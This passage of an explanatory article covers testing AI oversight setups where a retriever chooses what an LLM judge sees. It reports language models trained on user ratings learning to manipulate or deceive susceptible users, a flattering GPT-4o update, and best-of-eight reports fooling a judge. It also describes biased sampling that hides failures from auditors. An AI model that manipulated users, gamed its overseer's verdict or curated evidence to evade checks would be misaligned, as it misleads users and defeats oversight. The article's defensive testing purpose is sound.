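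Anger and sadness also changed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100, but only in surveys inside the feed. The surveys after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

There was no significant effect on time spent, sessions, likes or reposts. This suggests that a platform could reduce hostile content without losing much engagement, although the data are too noisy to be sure. For example, the repost rate was 1.07% in the group that saw more hostile posts and 0.52% among controls, yet the difference wasn't significant. If engagement does stay flat while feelings change, a developer who tracks only engagement will miss the change in feelings.

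### Turning the algorithm off may not undo what it did

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) offers an explanation for the null results at Meta. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Some participants had already been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The effects below are in standard deviations.

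| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the platform | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

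Switching the recommender on moved opinions about current issues to the right, but switching it off had no measurable effect. Neither change affected partisanship or polarisation, and both null results are precisely estimated.

The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people follow. It showed more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. In a purely chronological feed, conservative accounts would make up 9 percentage points more of what these people saw than of what people who had never switched saw. People who turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts, so much of its influence remains.

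The explanation is plausible but not certain. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also come from one platform during one summer, and a company can change its algorithm at any time.

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. The significant opinion effects on X were 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, around the smallest effect the Facebook study could rule out. If feelings towards the other party have a standard deviation of about 20 degrees, the reranking effects were also about 0.1 standard deviations. Feeds may well have small effects on people that depend on the type of content and the outcome. None of the experiments could detect whether ranking also changes what people write, because all participants' feeds drew on the same supply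 of posts.

The study on X gives builders a reason to be careful with rollbacks. Suppose a developer runs a retriever tuned on a judge's approvals for six months, then restores the old one. If the judge, the list of trusted sources or the training labels changed during those months, the old retriever now works with versions that the tuned one shaped. The developer has to restore those too, or at least compare them with copies from before the tuning.

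### Chatbots that learn from their users' ratings

A chatbot trained on its users' ratings is in a similar loop, but it writes what people see instead of choosing it. Krueger and colleagues had already warned that any training that uses human feedback can create an incentive to change people's preferences.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Adding safety training, or using a model judge to filter the training data, helped in some settings but backfired in others by making the manipulation subtler.

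Averages are therefore a poor safeguard. A random check of 100 conversations would include about two susceptible users, and 13% of such checks would include none. A tester has to cover these users deliberately, for instance by writing test conversations in which the user seems lonely or eager for approval.

A milder version has happened in a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed the combined changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

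Neither case shows that a chatbot changed anyone's lasting preferences. Flattery appeals to preferences people already have, so a better rating signal could correct it. To find out whether the raters are changing, a developer can ask regular users and a comparison group who don't use the system to rate the same set of old answers every few months. If only the regular users' ratings drift, the system has probably changed its overseers.

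## Set the selector's reward, then test the whole arrangement

Recommenders and chatbots learn from the reactions of people they can influence. The builder of an oversight system can often break this feedback loop by training the selector on something other than the overseer's verdict.

### Keep the verdict out of the selector's reward

A retriever has no incentive to sway the judge if its reward doesn't depend on the judge's verdict. The builder could instead reward it for finding relevant material, for finding refutations that a separate check confirms, or, where the correct verdicts are known, for leading the judge to them.

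Very little search is enough to exploit a judge whose verdict is the reward. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, kept a piece of work fixed, had a model write up to eight reports arguing that the work met every criterion, and selected the report that got the most criteria accepted. The judge and the writer were both Claude Opus 4.8. On one attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper, the judge accepted 8% of the unmet criteria with a single report and 30% with the best of eight. In a similar test on code, the share of defective patches that passed rose from 12% to 44%.

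The harm came from choosing among descriptions by the verdict they produced. A single honest description of a patch helped the checker tell good patches from bad ones, raising its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88. A retriever can't write new text, so it may have less room to mislead, but it can try far more than eight views during training.

The rule also has to cover the developer's choice among finished retrievers, which mustn't depend on how many reports each one gets approved. The rule's drawback is that a retriever can't learn which passages the judge needs if it never learns how the judge reacts.

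### Random passages and requests for more

A builder can reserve one of the five places in the view for a random passage, much like random exposure in a recommender. If the retriever has left out both corrections to the drug trial, the random passage will be one of them about 1% of the time, which does little to protect this report. But over 10,000 reports with similar gaps, the judge would see a correction about 100 times. If it rejected far more of those reports than the others, the builder would learn that the retriever was leaving out something important. Random places therefore help with monitoring, but they leave room for one fewer chosen passage per view.

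Letting the judge ask for more evidence has produced disappointing results. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, had a 9-billion-parameter model check 293 claims. They compared a single search with arrangements that let a model search again if it judged the evidence insufficient. With small stores of hand-picked evidence, the first search found everything the annotators had used for 226 of 228 claims. Allowing further searches took two to nine times as many model calls and brought no consistent gain.

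The harder test used a store of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages. The first search missed some of the reference evidence for 19 of 128 claims, so later searches had room to improve on it. Two follow-up search methods completed the evidence for at most three more claims in each of the two Wikipedia datasets. An agent that chose its own searches did worse than the single search, which gave the judge complete evidence for 109 claims. The agent found complete evidence for 98 claims but, acting as another selector, passed it all to the judge for only 85.

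In this experiment, nobody had trained the first search to hide anything. Requests should help more when the selector has an interest in the verdict, provided they go to a separate search rather than back to the same retriever. The judge also needs some sign that evidence is missing, such as an index entry called "Erratum".

### Narrow the channel

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Universality and Security Amplification* for limiting what can reach an overseer. This is part of iterated amplification, a plan in which an overseer answers a hard question by handing parts of it to copies of itself. Christiano worries about attacks, meaning messages that make an otherwise cooperative overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage. Adding more copies doesn't help if they all read the same argument. In what researchers call low-bandwidth oversight, each copy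 receives only a very simple question, which may leave no room for such an argument.

A small set of inputs is attractive because people can test it in advance. Christiano estimates that ten people could write about two million test questions in a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contained no attack, but unsafe assuming this about 10³⁰. These numbers are based on intuition. For comparison, two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow 10⁸ combinations.

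A builder can borrow the idea by restricting the selector's choice. If the selector must pick its five passages from a fixed top 20, there are 15,504 possible views, few enough to run the judge on all of them for a handful of reports. But this limits only the choice of passages. If outsiders can write them, the text can still contain anything.

Limiting what each overseer sees makes the system less capable. In Christiano's example, translation gets worse if no translator may see a whole sentence. After enough rounds of this, the overseers might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. A judge limited to small questions could decide whether two sentences concern the same drug trial, but another component, itself a selector, would have to choose which two sentences to compare.

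### Split the questions and keep the evidence together

When a record is too much for one judge, a builder may want to divide it among several, but this is risky. If four judges each receive 50 of the 200 passages at random, a report of the drug's benefit and the passage that corrects it will reach the same judge only about a quarter of the time.

Akinwande and colleagues instead divided the requirements, a method they call sharding, so that each judge call received all the evidence but returned fewer verdicts. On a replication attempt with 116 criteria, a single call reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 with expert grades (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Giving that call the whole panel's computing budget left kappa at 0.60, while dividing the criteria raised it to 0.79. The groups needn't be tiny. In one comparison, calls with 32 criteria each reached a kappa of 0.86,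 compared with 0.73 for calls with one, and used about a twenty-third of the input tokens.

For the best-of-eight reports, sharding also reduced the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepted, from 30% to 4%. But it helps only when a judge has too much to decide at once. On 22 questions about the reliability of clinical trials, it improved a small judge but not two stronger ones.

Sharding is also weak against a persuasive argument on each point. When a memo argued that a legal document met every requirement, Opus 4.8 accepted 51% of the unmet requirements as met. Sharding reduced this to 40%, and adding an advocate for the other side reduced it to 16%. The advocate helped less against an attacker who could rewrite the memo over five rounds. That attacker got 39% of the unmet requirements accepted at least once, compared with 55% under sharding alone. The advocate also made the judge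 reject 24% to 31% of the requirements that the document did meet.

### Limit what the judge may overrule

A builder can also leave the judge unchanged and limit what its verdict can change. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested such a rule for choosing among candidate answers to a question in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*. The default is the answer that most candidates share. The judge's choice replaces it only if that choice appears word for word in the retrieved evidence and the default doesn't. A third answer, which a model derives separately, is used only if it appears in the evidence and neither of the others does.

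On 300 questions, the majority answer was right 15.3% of the time, the judge's top choice 15.7%, and the answer chosen under the rule 17.3%. The scores are low partly because a small model wrote the candidate answers. In a final test on 30 new questions, the judge alone chose 3 right answers, the majority vote 6, and the same judge under the rule 8. The rule kept the majority answer on 22 questions and never replaced a right one. Thirty questions are too few to show that the rule beats the majority vote, but the difference between the judge's results with and without the rule is striking.

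The rule treats the evidence as reliable, so it is dangerous when a selector controls that evidence. If the retriever drops the corrections to the drug trial, the original figure is the only one in the view, and the rule protects it. The fixed evidence therefore has to come from a source outside the selector's control, such as a register of published corrections. Word-for-word matching also rejects correct paraphrases, and text that matches may not answer the question.

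Rules that override a judge also make mistakes. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied replaced any verdict that failed certain checks with "not enough information". On 100 real-world claims, this reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. One check was meant for claims about what somebody had said, but the word "declared" triggered it on a claim about a county's first coronavirus case, and the system discarded a correct refutation. In five other cases, the judge reasoned correctly but then entered the opposite verdict. The software detected the contradiction but could only withdraw the verdict, even though the judge's own assessments of the passages pointed to the right answer in all five cases.

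A builder should count correct verdicts before and after adding each rule, and prefer rules that send a case to a person. For example, the judges that Xu tested often ruled one way after listing evidence on both sides, so a rule could send a case to a person whenever the judge lists evidence both for and against.

### Hold the work and the judge fixed, and change the view

None of these choices guarantees that the verdict depends on the work rather than the selection. A tester can check this by rerunning finished cases with the same report, judge and prompt, changing only the view.

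1. Draw cases at random from the system's ordinary use, with each report and its whole pool.
2. Prepare four views of each pool. The selected view is the one the selector chose, and the random view has the same number of passages. In the opposed view, a separate search adds the strongest evidence against the original verdict. The full view is the whole pool, or as much of it as the judge can read.
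3. Run the judge five times on each view and take the majority verdict.
4. Compute the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes when another view replaces the selected one.
5. Ask someone who can read the whole pool, and who doesn't know which view led to which verdict, to decide which verdict was right.

The repeated runs are necessary because a judge can change its verdict on identical input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at the setting that should make their output most repeatable. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge, and he recommends at least five runs. In the fact-checking study, 20 of 293 verdicts changed when the researchers resent identical requests. A tester who ran each view once with a judge like that would find flips even if the selector had no effect.

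Majority voting removes most of this noise, except on near-ties. If single runs deviate 10% of the time on a case, the majority of five independent runs deviates 0.9% of the time. On a near-tie, where single runs deviate 40% of the time, the majority still deviates 32% of the time. The tester should therefore also compare two separate sets of five runs on the selected view to see how much noise remains.

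Suppose a test on 300 cases gave these invented results.

| View that replaces the selected one | Verdicts that flip | Selected view was right | Replacement was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected view, run again | 3 | – | – |
| Random | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Opposed | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Full | 18 | 4 | 14 |

The 20% flip rate against random views mainly shows that the retriever finds useful passages. Five random passages usually contain little of use, and the judge was right with the selected view in 51 of the 60 cases that flipped. The last row is more worrying, because in 14 of the 300 cases (4.7%) the judge was wrong with the selected view and right with the full pool. If 12 of those 14 mistakes were wrong approvals, the retriever probably selects passages that favour approval, since 12 or more would occur only 0.6% of the time if both kinds of mistake were equally likely. Repeating the test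 with the pre-tuning retriever would show whether the tuning caused this.

The fifth step needs a person because the full pool can mislead the judge too. On 34 claims that annotators had labelled as lacking evidence, Pavlíček and colleagues' system was right 24 times with the small store and 6 times with all of Wikipedia. With all of Wikipedia, it found related pages and usually judged the claim supported or refuted. The researchers didn't check whether some of those rulings were justified. The person should also review some cases that didn't flip, since the judge may make the same mistake with every view.

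For each wrong verdict, it also helps to record where the decisive evidence went missing. Pavlíček and colleagues did this for claims with reference evidence, using the single search.

| What happened to the reference evidence | Errors with small stores | Errors with full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but it did not reach the view | 2 | 3 |
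| It reached the view, and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| The software failed | 4 | 2 |

A better search would have fixed almost none of the errors in the middle column. With the full stores, most errors occurred alongside gaps in the evidence, although for real-world claims the researchers could trace only whole web pages, not the relevant text. A builder who knew only the overall accuracy might have spent the budget on the wrong component.

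### How many cases the test needs

If 5% of verdicts would flip, the chance that n random cases contain no flip is 0.95ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 59, so 59 cases give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. With 300 cases and no flips, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is 4.9%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

Fifty-nine cases can reveal a common problem but are too few to measure its rate. One flip in 59 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 9.1%. The cases must also be independent. A tester learns much less from 300 claims in ten reports than from 300 separate reports, because a single missing correction can affect every claim in a report.

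### Search for the worst view

Random views show what happens when nobody is trying to change the verdict. A selector trained on the verdict has tried many views and learned which ones work. Suppose each view has an independent 5% chance of flipping a given verdict. A search over N views then finds a flip with probability

1 − 0.95ᴺ

which is 34% for 8 views, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100.

Real views aren't independent, because they share passages. At the other extreme, 5% of reports might flip with every alternative view and the rest with none, so a search over 100 views would still succeed only 5% of the time. The average over random views is 5% in both cases, so it can't distinguish a judge that is safe on most reports from one that a search can almost always beat.

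The tester has to use software to try many views of each case and keep the one most favourable to the wrong verdict, then report the success rate for 1, 10 and 100 views. Akinwande and colleagues' experiment produced a result of this kind, a rise from 8% to 30%. Eight independent tries at each criterion would have given 49%, but their attacker had to find a single report that worked on all the criteria together.

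A search can also find views that succeed only because the judge made a random error. If the judge errs at random on 1% of runs, a search over 100 views has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, so the winning view needs five fresh runs before it counts. A weak search can't rule out a problem, just as a weak hostile selector can't in Merlin-Arthur training, so the tester should try at least as many views as the selector did in training, if feasible.

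### The tester must draw the sample

This arithmetic assumes the cases are chosen at random. A developer with 10,000 logged cases, of which 500 would flip, could hand over 300 of the other 9,500 and truthfully report no flips. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows why checking whether the 300 resemble the rest isn't a safe way to catch this.

In their scenario, a decision-maker treats two groups unequally and publishes a subset of the decisions as proof of fairness. The crude way to cheat is to pick the desired number of cases for each combination of group and outcome. That evens out the approval rates but may distort other features, such as income, which a suspicious outsider could notice. The better way is to meet the same quotas while changing everything else as little as possible:

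minimise W(μ, ν), subject to μ ∈ P(k)

ν is the honest sampling plan, which gives every record the same chance, and μ is the biased one. P(k) contains all plans that meet the quotas k. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one plan into the other, counting how much probability moves and how far. The algorithm treats this as routing goods through a network with the least total work, where moving probability between two records takes more work the less alike they are. It takes a few seconds for a few thousand records.

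In a simulated loan example, approval rates differed by 20 percentage points between the groups. The decision-maker published 200 of 1,000 cases, and the gap was below 10 points in those cases. The detector had 200 independent applicants for comparison and knew that income was the feature that mattered. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the published sample had an overall approval rate of 60%, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the false-alarm rate expected for an honest sample.

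Fukuchi and colleagues also used real records from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. From 4,000 records, they selected 2,000 that made the tool look much fairer across races. The selection was indistinguishable from a random one by Wasserstein distance. The results on census records were similar. Their theorem bounds how much better than chance a detector can do using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so detectors using other tests might do better.

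Noisy decisions make the cheating easier. When similar applicants get different decisions by chance, the decision-maker can pick cases by outcome without changing the mix of applicants. In that version of the loan example, samples with any approval rate from 25% to 95% escaped detection. A judge that is inconsistent on close cases would let a dishonest developer do the same.

A detector with the complete data does better, but not well enough. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues applied seven statistical tests to samples from seven datasets. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. Regulators often require at least 0.8. For four of the datasets, the table gives the highest score a sample reached without failing any test.

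| Dataset | All the data | 10% sample | 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |

Larger samples leave less room to cheat, but even a sample of a fifth of the data could make two of these four systems appear to meet the standard. Lafargue and colleagues advise auditors not to let the audited party choose the sample freely.

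For the flip test, the developer should give the tester a complete numbered list of cases before the tester draws any random numbers. A case whose pool is missing should count as a failure, because otherwise the developer could hide failures by withholding pools. The cases should come from ordinary use, because a system that can detect a test may behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

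### Accept, limit or reject

The builder should set a tolerable rate of wrong approvals before seeing any results. For the drug report it might be 1%.

- Reject the arrangement if the tester can't draw the cases or recover their pools. Also reject it if wrong approvals exceed the limit in ordinary cases and adding an opposing selector doesn't bring them below it.
- Limit it if ordinary cases pass but the search for the worst view doesn't, or if the selector's reward depends on the judge's approval. The judge can then sort reports for people to check, but its approval shouldn't publish a report or train a model.
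- Accept it if the judge's approval stays out of the selector's reward and the tester can be 95% confident that wrong approvals are below the limit, both in ordinary cases and under search. With a limit of 1%, about 300 cases without a single wrong approval would be enough.

Many arrangements will fail the last condition and end up limited, given what a search over eight reports achieved. Acceptance applies only to the version the tester examined, so a retrained selector or a new judge needs a fresh sample.
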